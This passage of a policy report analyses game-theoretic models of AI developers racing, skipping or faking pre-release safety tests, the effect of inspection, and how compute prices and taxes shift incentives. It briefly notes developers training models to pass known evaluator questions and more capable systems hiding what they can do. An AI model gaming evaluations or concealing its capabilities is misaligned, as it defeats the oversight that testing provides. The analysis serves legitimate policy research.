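When news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stopped falls behind its rival while the danger continues. In one of the paper's examples, if the news takes more than 15 time units on average to arrive, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, which makes disaster certain. If the news arrives quickly enough, the firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first.

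Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival might be irrational and never stop. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, either stopping at once or racing forever can be an equilibrium. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

Faster news can reduce cooperation when trust is moderate. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The danger is so high that both firms can still stop together, but only if news takes more than about 2.3 time units to arrive. If news takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to keep going until it learns that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below about 0.6 units, a firm is willing to stop first because a rational rival will follow quickly.

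A modest improvement in reporting, such as publishing testing plans monthly, could tempt a cautious developer to wait for a rival's report before delaying its own release. Daily contact through a shared evaluator might remove that temptation.

### Leaders and laggards

So far the developers have been equals, apart from the newcomer. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a leading country and a lagging one would each accept a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost all economically relevant work. Each country either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. A country that pauses can still win, but is less likely to, so the choice is more like one between thorough testing and a hurried release than the word "moratorium" suggests.

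The outcome depends mainly on C, the harm from losing control of the AI as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race with fairly low uncertainty about who will win. The leader in the last column has an 88% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

| Outcome | Value of C if evenly matched | Value of C with a clear leader |
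|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Evenly matched countries face a stag hunt over a wide range of costs. A clear leader doesn't need to trust its rival in the same way, because it will probably win even if it pauses and the laggard races. The laggard has more to gain from racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% if the leader pauses.

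When countries are unequal, a joint pause becomes possible only once the harm from a catastrophe reaches 3.6, instead of 1.6 when they are evenly matched. Above 3.6, however, a joint pause is the only equilibrium for unequal countries, while evenly matched countries would need the harm to reach 8.9 to be as sure of each other. An industry that wants stable testing has to build trust among developers if they are similar, or give the laggards a reason to test if one developer is far ahead.

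One way to keep testing high is to reduce how much a developer loses by losing the race. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the laggard would accept a joint pause once C exceeded 2.2. Sharing access to the leader's technology might reduce the loss for companies, but it could also make the race closer by helping laggards catch up.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, the public and governments increasingly see AI as dangerous. Their evidence shows growing concern, but it can't show whether the people in charge put C at 1, 3 or 10. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Its model also has each country choose only once and assumes that both know how far apart they are.

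Laggards are not always more dangerous than leaders. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, falling behind led people playing an AI race game to develop less safely.

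Disclosing the results of dangerous-capability tests can also change how close the race appears, because they show how capable a model is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities lowers risk when states discover they are far apart, because they compete less, but raises it when the race is close, because both have more reason to cut corners. An inspector might therefore do better to confirm that a developer has tested properly without publishing its scores.

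### Tests that only look thorough

A developer can also run a superficial test that looks like the real thing. Suppose, in the two-developer example, that such a test costs 5 instead of 16, takes half as long, and removes half of the danger. It gives a developer half the usual head start over a rival that tests fully, and costs it half the usual head start against a rival that skips. By arithmetic, the developer's payoffs are:

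| | Rival tests fully | Rival tests superficially | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests fully | 84 | 64 | 44 |
| Developer tests superficially | 85 | 67.25 | 49.5 |
| Developer skips | 80 | 64.5 | 49 |

Public testing by every developer can be stable because the tests are poor. The superficial test is each developer's best choice whatever the other does, so both run it. Every company would be counted as testing, but the chance of disaster would still be 28%, compared with zero under full testing and 51% with no testing. Each developer would get about 67 instead of 84.

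Developers that audit themselves can miss harm even when they are sincere. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models people choosing between two AI agents, one of which audits its own actions for harm. The audit isn't enough in general to protect the community, because it may measure the wrong harms or end too soon. An AI developer has a similar problem if it tests carefully for dangers that are easy to measure and ignores the rest.

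Published audit measures can also be gamed. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026), a paper on safety audits of online platforms, acknowledges that analysing weak measures can help auditors improve them but can also show platforms where the weaknesses are. Developers that know exactly which questions an evaluator will ask could likewise train a model to pass without making it much safer.

### What outside verification changes

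An outside inspector can make full testing the better choice without catching every superficial test. Suppose a developer caught running a superficial test must then run the full tests, which leaves it with a payoff of 79. If its rival tests fully, the developer does better by testing fully from the start as long as the inspector catches more than one in six superficial tests. An inspection fee that is the same for every developer doesn't affect this choice.

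But even perfect inspection wouldn't guarantee full testing. If superficial tests no longer fool anyone but developers can still skip testing, they are back in the original game, where both could end up skipping, with payoffs of 49 each instead of about 67. Strict standards for voluntary tests could therefore leave everyone worse off than superficial tests did, unless something also persuades developers to test.

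In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much inspection is needed to sustain a pause between two countries. In an invented example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if it escapes detection. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country resumes too, and both get 1. Once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%, cheating has a lower expected payoff than keeping to the pause.

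If a cheater needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader, inspectors can deter cheating even if they take 31 months on average to find a violation. But a country that cheated for other reasons would still have a 68% chance of catching up before inspectors found out. Lowering that chance would take more inspection than deterrence requires.

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation, so it won't accept inspections that cost more than that. In the example, inspections are therefore worth their cost only if a cheater needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, and after 18.9 months the catch-up time falls below this minimum. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

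Gan's example concerns a pause between countries, but the timing problem also applies to testing. If faster computers let a developer turn a skipped test into a decisive lead in weeks instead of months, inspectors who used to be fast enough would be too slow. A testing agreement would need more frequent inspections even if nobody's intentions had changed.

### Repeated play supports racing too

Developers release one model after another, so they can respond to what their rivals did last time. Suppose each generation of models is a new round of the five-developer example, with a fresh stake of 100, and one developer always skips testing. The other four agree to test as long as all four do, and to skip forever if any of them stops.

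A developer that broke the agreement would get 56.5 instead of 51.5 in one round and about 17 in every later round, so it does better to keep testing if it values the next round at least 13% as much as the current one. In a single round, one developer that always skips testing would have ended testing, but with repeated rounds, the other four can continue.

The same repetition can also keep all five developers skipping tests. If the others will skip whatever it does, a developer that tests alone loses about 19 in every round and gets nothing in return. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, when progress is hidden, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is high, because a firm that slows down alone can't hold back the frontier while its equally capable rival races. Gan similarly finds that after two countries agree to inspections, it remains an equilibrium for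 both to cheat.

Repeated play can also support outcomes that are neither safe nor an all-out race. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for some hazards and discount rates, two firms can both earn more by taking turns developing beyond the safety threshold than by pacing. When the hazard is low and firms discount the future heavily enough, equally capable firms that start at the threshold race forever in every equilibrium, so no threat of future punishment can make them pace.

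Even where a threat should work, developers may not believe it. If the four developers that test carried out their threat to stop, all five would release untested systems, with an 83% chance of disaster in each round. Once the others skip testing, each developer does best to skip it too, so the punishment can sustain itself. But the four would all be better off if they forgave the first lapse and resumed testing, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep testing.

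## How does the price of compute change spending on safety?

Developers buy or rent the computing power ("compute") they use for testing, and a government or a large cloud company could change what they pay for it. The published models closest to this question describe how much safety each developer chooses as compute becomes more expensive or scarcer. They cover all safety work that uses compute, including pre-release testing. They predict how much safety there is in a given equilibrium, but not which equilibrium developers will reach when everyone testing and no one testing are both self-sustaining.

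### A race in which developers buy compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers racing to build a powerful AI system. Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A developer that uses X_p units for performance and X_s units for safety gets

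p = B × X_p^β (performance)

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ) (safety).

A and B measure how productive compute is in each use. The exponents α and β measure how quickly the results grow with compute. At 0.5, for example, a developer needs four times the compute to double the result. The last exponent, θ, determines how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer does more safety work. If θ is negative, a system that performs better is also easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ might be low or negative for self-driving cars, because few people would buy one that wasn't both capable and safe.

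The model measures safety, s, as the odds against a developer causing a disaster. At s = 4, the odds are 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance of not causing one. In the main version of the model, each developer's system can cause a disaster independently, so there is a 64% chance that two developers with s = 4 both avoid one. In a second version, only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance of all the developers. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses d. Writing σ for the chance of no disaster, a developer's expected payoff in the main version is

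σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p).

Jensen and colleagues chose these formulas for performance and safety because experiments show that neural networks' performance tends to grow with compute in this way. They acknowledge that there is much less evidence that safety does. They leave out staff and other inputs because this keeps the model simple and because companies can adjust their use of compute more easily than they can hire researchers.

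The model has no convenient exact solution, so Jensen and colleagues solve it by computer. Their program guesses what each developer spends, then works out each developer's best response to the others and repeats that step until the amounts stop changing, which gives a Nash equilibrium. They check each general claim at a limited number of parameter values, and describe the claims as robust observations about the model, not as mathematical proofs.

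### When more expensive compute makes AI safer

If the developers are identical, raising the price of compute for all of them increases safety only if θ is greater than α/β. The reason is easiest to see by supposing that developers respond to the higher price by cutting both uses of compute in the same proportion. If they multiply both amounts by c, performance changes by a factor of c^β, and safety changes by

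c^α × c^(−θβ) = c^(α − θβ).

A price cut means c is less than 1, so safety rises only if the exponent is negative, which means θ > α/β. Less safety work makes each system more dangerous, but lower performance makes it easier to keep safe. When θ is high enough, the effect of lower performance is larger.

With α = β = 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. Suppose a developer starts with safety odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of not causing a disaster. At θ = 0.5, the exponent is 0.25, so halving all compute multiplies the odds by 0.84 and lowers that chance to 88%. At θ = 1.5, the exponent is −0.25, so halving all compute multiplies the odds by 1.19 and raises the chance to 91%.

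Developers can also change how they divide their compute. The table shows the full response of two identical developers when the price doubles. Its figures come from putting invented numbers into the payoff formula, not from a published result. In a disaster, each developer loses half the value of the prize (d = 0.5), and A is set so that both cases start with odds of 9 to 1.

| Effect of doubling the price | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
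|---|---|---|
| Compute used for performance | −53% | −45% |
| Compute used for safety | −46% | −52% |
| Money spent on safety | +8% | −5% |
| Chance of no disaster | 81% to 79% | 81% to 82% |

A rise in the price of compute can move safety spending and safety in opposite directions. At θ = 0.5, developers spend more on safety but end up less safe, because their larger safety budgets buy less compute than before. At θ = 1.5, they spend less and end up safer, because their weaker systems need less safety work. A regulator that judged the price rise by companies' safety budgets would be wrong in both cases. The price rise has little effect on the chance of disaster, although that depends on the numbers chosen.

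*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* states the condition backwards in one sentence of its introduction, but its formal claim, derivation and graph all match the version given here.

Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, in which helpful and harmless language models improved with size at similar rates, as a sign that safety might keep up with performance. Those models were far less capable than today's. For pre-release testing, θ could be high if each new ability creates another danger to check, or if more capable systems become better at hiding what they can do.

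### Subsidising one developer

A cloud company can charge developers different prices. Jensen and colleagues mention OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example of special terms for one developer. In their model, a large enough discount for a single developer brings the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because the other developers can no longer compete. The favoured developer can then win with little effort on performance and use its cheap compute for safety.

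A smaller discount can make a disaster more likely, because it lets one developer go faster while its rivals are still competing. Even the result for large discounts depends on the prize having a fixed value. If a developer also valued better performance for its own sake, it would keep using some of the cheap compute to improve performance after its rivals had dropped out.

Choosing which developer to subsidise is harder when the discount is moderate. Jensen and colleagues examine a case where one developer gets twice as much performance as the other from the same compute, and a subsidy halves the price of compute. When θ is very high, it is safest to subsidise neither. When θ is only moderately high, it is safest to subsidise the more productive developer, because a longer lead lets it spend less on performance and more on safety.

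When θ is low, the best policy depends partly on who can cause a disaster. If either developer can cause one, helping the more productive developer is worse than helping the other, because it pushes the trailing developer to cut corners. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more productive developer is better as long as θ is above −1.

Subsidising the more cautious developer can make a disaster more likely. Suppose one developer is more cautious because it thinks safety is harder to achieve. If its rival thinks safety takes almost no effort, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidise the cautious developer. If their beliefs are closer together, subsidising the rival may be safer.

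If one developer is more cautious because it would lose more in a disaster, it is often safer to subsidise its rival. When the cautious developer gets the discount, the rival reduces safety to keep up. When the rival gets it, the rival is under less pressure to reduce safety, and the cautious developer doesn't give up much safety to catch up. There are exceptions, and Jensen and colleagues could find no simple rule for them.

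In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, his own summary of the paper, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. He thinks a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better, because it would reward safety directly instead of relying on developers to use some of the cheaper compute for safety.

### Why two equilibria are rare in this model

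Jensen and colleagues report that they rarely found more than one equilibrium unless a developer's choice made payoffs jump. This could happen at extreme parameter values, where a developer might prefer to produce nothing. They didn't study those cases because their model doesn't let developers enter or leave the race.

Their developers still have some of the airlines' reason to copy each other, since a rival's disaster would destroy the prize however careful a developer was itself. But a developer can adjust its safety work a little in response to its rival, and these adjustments are usually too weak to sustain two equilibria, as in the earlier example where the cost of testing rose steeply. The worked example has two equilibria because each developer must either pay the full cost of testing and give up the head start, or do neither.

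The computer program may also make cases with only one equilibrium look more common than they are. It stops at the first equilibrium it reaches, so it would miss a second one unless somebody ran it again from a different starting point.

### Why the number of firms matters

Developers' compute can also be limited in quantity, whatever its price. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to end in catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

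In the model, firms expect to gain from AGI being achieved if the market is smaller than a critical size. Above that size, they expect to lose on average but race anyway. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that the other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

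Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. Extra resources may make AI safer when there are few firms, according to the school's account, because each can do more safety work alongside its capability work. It follows that extra resources make AI more dangerous above the critical size.

A simple invented model, which is not the one in the paper, shows how such a reversal can come about. Each firm has resources R and spends a share z of them on speed. It reaches AGI at a rate of R × z per year, and if it gets there first, the chance of catastrophe is also z. Safe AGI is worth 1 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 1, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. A firm's expected payoff is then

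R(z(1 − z) − S) / (0.1 + RT),

where T is the sum of all the firms' shares and S is the sum of their squares. The table gives the equilibrium when all firms are alike.

| Number of firms | Average value of AGI to each firm (R = 0.1) | Chance of catastrophe (R = 0.1) | Chance of catastrophe (R = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.14 | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | −0.12 | 26.7% | 28.2% |

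With two firms, each expects to gain from the race. Extra resources bring that gain closer, so each has more to lose by rushing into a catastrophe. With five firms, each expects a loss, though it would still gain by winning. Extra resources bring the expected loss closer, which gives each firm more reason to try to win. If the five firms instead had to share the resources of the two, the chance of catastrophe would be 26.0%, compared with 23.9% for two firms.

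Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when one firm believably commits to safety, its rivals slow down, and everyone can end up better off. This response is weak in the invented model. If one of two firms with R = 0.1 halves the share it spends on speed, the other cuts its own share only from 23.9% to 23.0%.

These incentives might help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while investing heavily in the race. Bueno de Mesquita said that companies may support common rules because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A government project that put safety first could also make private firms more cautious. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

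In earlier work, Polborn (2025) found that a race becomes dangerous once it has two competitors, but that adding more makes them less reckless. In this model, all the players choose the same level of activity, even if some value the prize more than others, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be equilibria. The two models may disagree because Polborn's players choose a level of activity instead of dividing a fixed pool of resources. The advice to limit the number of firms is therefore less secure than the later paper alone would suggest.

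### Taking safety compute from customers

AI companies also use compute to serve customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from serving customers or from research that makes AI more capable. He models one lab under a regulator that wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe while limiting the loss of service to customers and the delay to new capabilities.

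In the main scenario, the lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to go from automating coding to having AI that outperforms top experts at everything, with an assumed 75% chance of losing control of its AI along the way.

A unit of compute adds the same amount of safety research whether it is taken from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers gives them less service but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives researchers more time to learn how to make each level of capability safe, but the lab also spends longer at each dangerous level. Customers also wait longer for the finished system.

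The loss from that wait depends on how the lab uses the compute freed from capability research once the system is finished. In the main scenario, taking safety compute from customers loses less than taking it from capability research if customers would receive more than 63.5% of the lab's compute after the system is finished. Below that share, some safety compute should also come from capability research. If customers could immediately use all the freed compute, their share would rise from 45% to 95%, so safety compute should come from them. If they could use none of it, their share would stay at 45%, and they would lose much less from a delay in finishing the system.

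In this scenario, a lab can substantially reduce the chance of catastrophe by moving compute from customers to safety work. If customers give up about two months' worth of their normal service over the 18 months, and the lab does most of the safety work early, the chance falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a version with a lower starting risk. Early work is more valuable because what researchers learn protects against all the danger that remains. Letting the lab cut capability research as well would reduce either final figure by less than one more percentage point.

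Capability research becomes a better source of compute as the safety programme grows, because each further cut to customers' compute harms them more when they have less left. When the regulator allows customers to lose three times as much, the 63.5% threshold rises above 100%, so capability research is the better source even if customers could use every chip it frees.

The answer also depends on how much compute already goes to research. If capability research uses more than about 64% of a lab's compute, capability research is the cheaper source even in the main scenario. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share can include safety work and internal use as well as capability research, so it doesn't show that the lab is above the threshold.

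Gan's model does not include a rival that reacts to what the lab does. Instead, the regulator's limit on delay, 12 months in the scenario, represents the risk that a competitor might overtake the lab. A real lab that moved compute from serving customers to safety could lose those customers to a rival, so it would lose more business by doing this alone than if every lab did the same.

### What makes the results differ

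The two race models give different conditions for more compute to make AI safer because they include different effects. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect on safety depends on θ, a parameter that describes the technology. Better performance in this model improves a developer's chance of winning but doesn't bring the result sooner. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources make AGI arrive sooner, and the effect on safety depends on whether firms expect to gain or lose when it arrives.

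In the invented model of two to five firms, the chance of catastrophe depends only on how a firm divides its resources between speed and safety, so increasing both in proportion leaves the danger unchanged. This corresponds to θ = α/β, the point at which the price of compute has no effect on safety in Jensen and colleagues' model. The changes in the table therefore come entirely from how soon firms expect the race to end.

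If both effects are real, a higher price for compute is most likely to improve safety when there are many firms and θ is high, and most likely to reduce it when there are few firms and θ is low. In the other two cases, the effects work against each other, and neither model shows which is larger.

If Jensen and colleagues' identical developers had a fixed amount of compute to divide instead of buying it, halving that amount would still improve safety only if θ were greater than α/β.

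The mix of staff and compute in safety work matters much more. Pre-release testing needs skilled people as well as compute, and a higher price for compute doesn't raise their pay. Suppose that safety in Jensen and colleagues' model came entirely from staff, while performance still came from compute. By the same arithmetic, with α still at 0.5, a higher compute price would improve safety whenever θ was above zero, instead of only when θ was above α/β. Developers would slow down, and the cost of their safety work wouldn't change.

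## Can a compute tax move developers from skipping tests to running them?

In the worked example, a compute tax can move both developers from skipping tests to running them, but only if it exempts testing and greatly weakens the advantage of releasing early. A tax on all compute can instead end testing that was already under way. The example's figures are again arithmetic, not published results.

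### How a tax moves the equilibria

Testing is worth 30 to a developer if its rival tests and 21 if its rival skips. The tests cost c = 16 and the developer gives up a head start of h = 10, so the full cost is 26. A tax can change the full cost by making tests more expensive, by changing what a developer gains from releasing first, or both. If the full cost after tax is K, a developer tests only if it thinks the probability that its rival will test is above

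(K − 21) / 9.

This adoption threshold is 56% without a tax. As before, the low-testing equilibrium disappears if K falls below 21, and the high-testing equilibrium disappears if K rises above 30.

Milgrom and Roberts's theorem on how equilibria move, an example of what economists call *monotone comparative statics*, implies that if a tax makes testing more attractive to every developer, it can't reduce testing in either the highest or the lowest equilibrium. Nor can a tax increase testing in either equilibrium if it makes testing less attractive to every developer. The theorem doesn't apply if a tax encourages one developer to test and discourages another.

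### A tax on all compute

Suppose the testing cost of 16 consists of 6 for staff and delay and 10 for compute (10 units at a price of 1). A 50% tax on all compute raises the compute bill to 15 and the cost of testing to 21. If the head start stays at 10, the full cost is 31.

| Developer's payoff | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 79 | 39 |
| Developer skips | 80 | 49 |

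Skipping tests is now better in both columns, so the high-testing equilibrium no longer exists and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the tax on compute used for training and serving customers. A developer pays that tax whether or not it tests, so the tax doesn't affect that choice unless it shrinks the business that testing protects.

Lower rates leave both equilibria in place but make the better one harder to reach.

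| Tax on all compute | Full cost of testing | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 56% |
| 10% | 27 | 67% |
| 20% | 28 | 78% |
| 30% | 29 | 89% |
| Above 40% | Above 30 | No confidence is enough |

The damage depends on how much compute the tests use. If compute accounted for only 2 units and staff and delay for the other 14, the 50% tax would add 1 unit to the full cost instead of 5. More expensive compute might also make untested systems somewhat safer if, as *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* requires, safety work needs a growing share of compute as performance rises.

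### A tax that exempts testing

Now suppose the tax exempts compute used for testing and cuts the head start from 10 to 4. The tests still cost 16, so the full cost of testing is 16 + 4 = 20.

| Developer's payoff | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 84 | 50 |
| Developer skips | 74 | 49 |

A developer does better by testing than by skipping, by 10 if its rival tests and by 1 if its rival skips. Each developer therefore tests without having to trust the other, and the low-testing equilibrium disappears.

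The whole effect depends on the assumption that the tax shrinks the head start. If a developer needs a lot of compute to serve the customers it wins by releasing first, a tax might lead it to buy less compute and win fewer customers before its rival releases. A tax on training could also make it harder to turn a few weeks' lead into an earlier next model. But the head start might grow instead, because expensive compute also makes it harder for a late developer to catch up.

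If testing is exempt, the break-even point is a head start of 5, so the tax has to cut the original head start by more than half. Reaching break-even is much harder if the tax also covers tests. At a rate of 50%, the head start has to fall below 9 to preserve the high-testing equilibrium, and below 5 to make developers more inclined to test than they were without a tax. Even eliminating the head start would only lower the full cost to 21, the point at which a lone tester breaks even.

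A tax could also reduce the value of a head start by making every customer less profitable, but that would reduce the developer's stake V as well. Suppose it cuts both by 20%. Testing alongside a rival that tests is then worth 24, and the full cost of testing is also 24 (16 for the tests and 8 for the lost head start). Any larger cut to both ends the high-testing equilibrium, even though tests are exempt from the tax. The tax therefore has to reduce the reward for being early much more than it reduces the value of the business. This matters less if the people in charge also fear losing things that no tax affects, such as their own lives.

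### What happens when the tax ends

If the government lifts the second tax, the head start returns to 10 and both equilibria exist again. But each developer now has a rival that tests, so it gains 4 by continuing to test. Both skipped tests before the tax, when costs and the market were the same. A temporary tax can therefore have a lasting effect, which economists call *hysteresis*.

The tax has to last long enough for both developers to set up testing programmes, and each must be at least 56% sure that the other will keep testing after it ends. Their record of testing under the tax helps, but it is weaker evidence than a record of voluntary testing, because each knows the tax gave the other a reason to test. Skipping is also narrowly risk dominant at a full cost of 26, so serious doubt would tend to push them back to skipping. A small permanent tax that held the head start at 9 would lower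 the required confidence to 44%. If 2 of the testing cost of 16 were a one-off cost of hiring a team and building a laboratory, the full cost after the tax would be 24 and the required confidence would fall to 33%.

A badly designed temporary tax can do lasting damage in the same way. If both developers are testing when the government introduces the 50% tax on all compute, both stop. When the tax ends, neither resumes, because each would lose 5 by testing while its rival skips. They would return to testing only if they made a promise that both believed, or if a separate policy brought the full cost below 21.

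A tax is much less effective in the five-developer version of the example. The low-testing equilibrium survives there until the full cost of testing falls below 7.2, and the tests alone cost 16, so even a tax that eliminated the head start couldn't remove the equilibrium. Testing would then be worthwhile for a developer if one rival skipped tests but not if two did, so the government would also have to pay for some of the tests.

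### What lawmakers want AI taxes to do

Most current tax proposals have little to do with testing. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, AI chips and tokens, the small units of text that models process. In his summary, taxes could raise revenue, make data centres bear the costs they impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check corporate power.

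*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill concerned mainly with jobs. Major AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was greater. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would create jobs in fields such as construction and child care. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a similar 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, which would be redistributed.

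Several senators want to tax data centres instead. According to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), Ruben Gallego proposes a 10% excise tax on data centres' gross revenue. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate's tax committee, has drafted a similar tax but has not set the rate. The law firm thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a tax as a standalone bill but could add it to a larger one. *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, Akin, attributes the momentum to electricity prices, local opposition and the need for revenue.

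A tax like Gallego's would work like the first case, but on a smaller scale. If data centres passed all of it on, compute would cost about 11% more. In the worked example, that would add 1.1 to the cost of testing and raise the confidence a developer needs from 56% to 68%, if the head start doesn't change. A tax on AI revenue would mostly not apply to the compute used for tests, but it would reduce the profits that testing protects.

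A few writers do consider safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, suggests taxing training runs at a rate that rises faster than their size, because he thinks very large runs are the most dangerous. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, include catastrophic risk among the harms that AI companies impose on others. They argue that taxes can discourage harmful activity, distribute costs and gains, and pay for oversight that governments can't currently afford. They also note that Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, while many other laws need a supermajority.

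Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers are arguing over which tax to choose before deciding what it should achieve. The purpose matters here because a tax meant to move developers to testing can end once they have switched, while one meant to fund public services has to continue.

### Spending the revenue on tests

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and spend the money on safety research. He leaves the question open. His model calculates how much of its income a society should spend on reducing a one-time risk of extinction, and it doesn't include a tax or competing companies.

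American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. In Jones's main case, the risk over the next decade is 1%, and unlimited spending could remove half of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year. When Jones varies the assumptions across 10 million simulations, the best amount averages 8.1%. It is zero in about a third of them, because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it.

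These sums are far larger than the proposed taxes would raise. Even 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Akin reports that Senator Mark Warner's plan to deny AI data centres a tax break on new equipment would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. That is about $3 billion a year, or roughly a hundredth of the $310 billion.

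Jones told Gilson that the race is a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each lab thinks slowing down won't change what happens. Returning the compute tax revenue to developers that test would change that reasoning, but spending it on university research would not.

Suppose each developer uses 90 units of compute for purposes other than testing, and the government taxes these at 6%. Each developer owes 5.4 whether or not it tests. If the government refunds the tax in full to those that test, testing costs them 10.6 instead of 16, and the full cost falls to 20.6. Each developer then does better by testing, whether or not its rival tests.

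The refund works at any rate above about 5.6%, even if the head start doesn't change, so it is a safer design than a tax meant to weaken the advantage of being early. Somebody still has to check the tests, since developers would otherwise claim refunds for superficial ones.

### Telling tests from other computing

An exemption works only if officials can recognise testing. Gan notes that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to separate safety research from capability research. Legitimate safety research can also make systems more capable. He quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use.

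Developers can undo the exemption by mislabelling a small amount of ordinary compute as testing. Under a 50% tax that exempts up to 10 units of testing compute and cuts the head start to 4, a lone tester is only 1 better off than a skipper. A skipper that claims the full exemption for ordinary work saves 5. Testing then costs 21 more than skipping, as it would without the exemption, and the head start brings the full cost to 25. This leaves a lone tester worse off than a skipper, so the low-testing equilibrium returns. Mislabelling just over 2 units is enough, because it saves the skipper just over 1.

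A tax on training alone would spare most dangerous-capability tests without anyone having to identify them, because they mostly run a model that already exists. It would still fall on testers when they retrain a model to see whether its safeguards survive, as they sometimes do. It could also miss some training, because some methods have a model produce large amounts of its own practice material, which can look like ordinary use.

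### Rivals abroad

The most common objection to a compute tax is that companies would move or shift their work elsewhere. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that supporters of the tax overlook its economic effects. According to PYMNTS, the economist Pascual Restrepo warned that heavy taxation could push American AI development overseas, and that a general tax would also slow uses such as drug discovery. Faivre and Cen likewise expect that taxing electricity or water could lead companies to look for the cheapest jurisdiction.

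Governments could tax companies for moving data centres abroad. In November 2026, Donald Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American technology companies that build AI data centres in other countries. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*, he gave no details and hadn't yet told his officials.

Suppose neither developer in the worked example can move abroad, and only one of them pays the tax. A 50% tax on all its compute raises its full cost to 31, so it skips testing. Its foreign rival's full cost is still 26. But the rival now expects the taxed developer to skip, so it stops testing too, even though its own country never adopted the tax.

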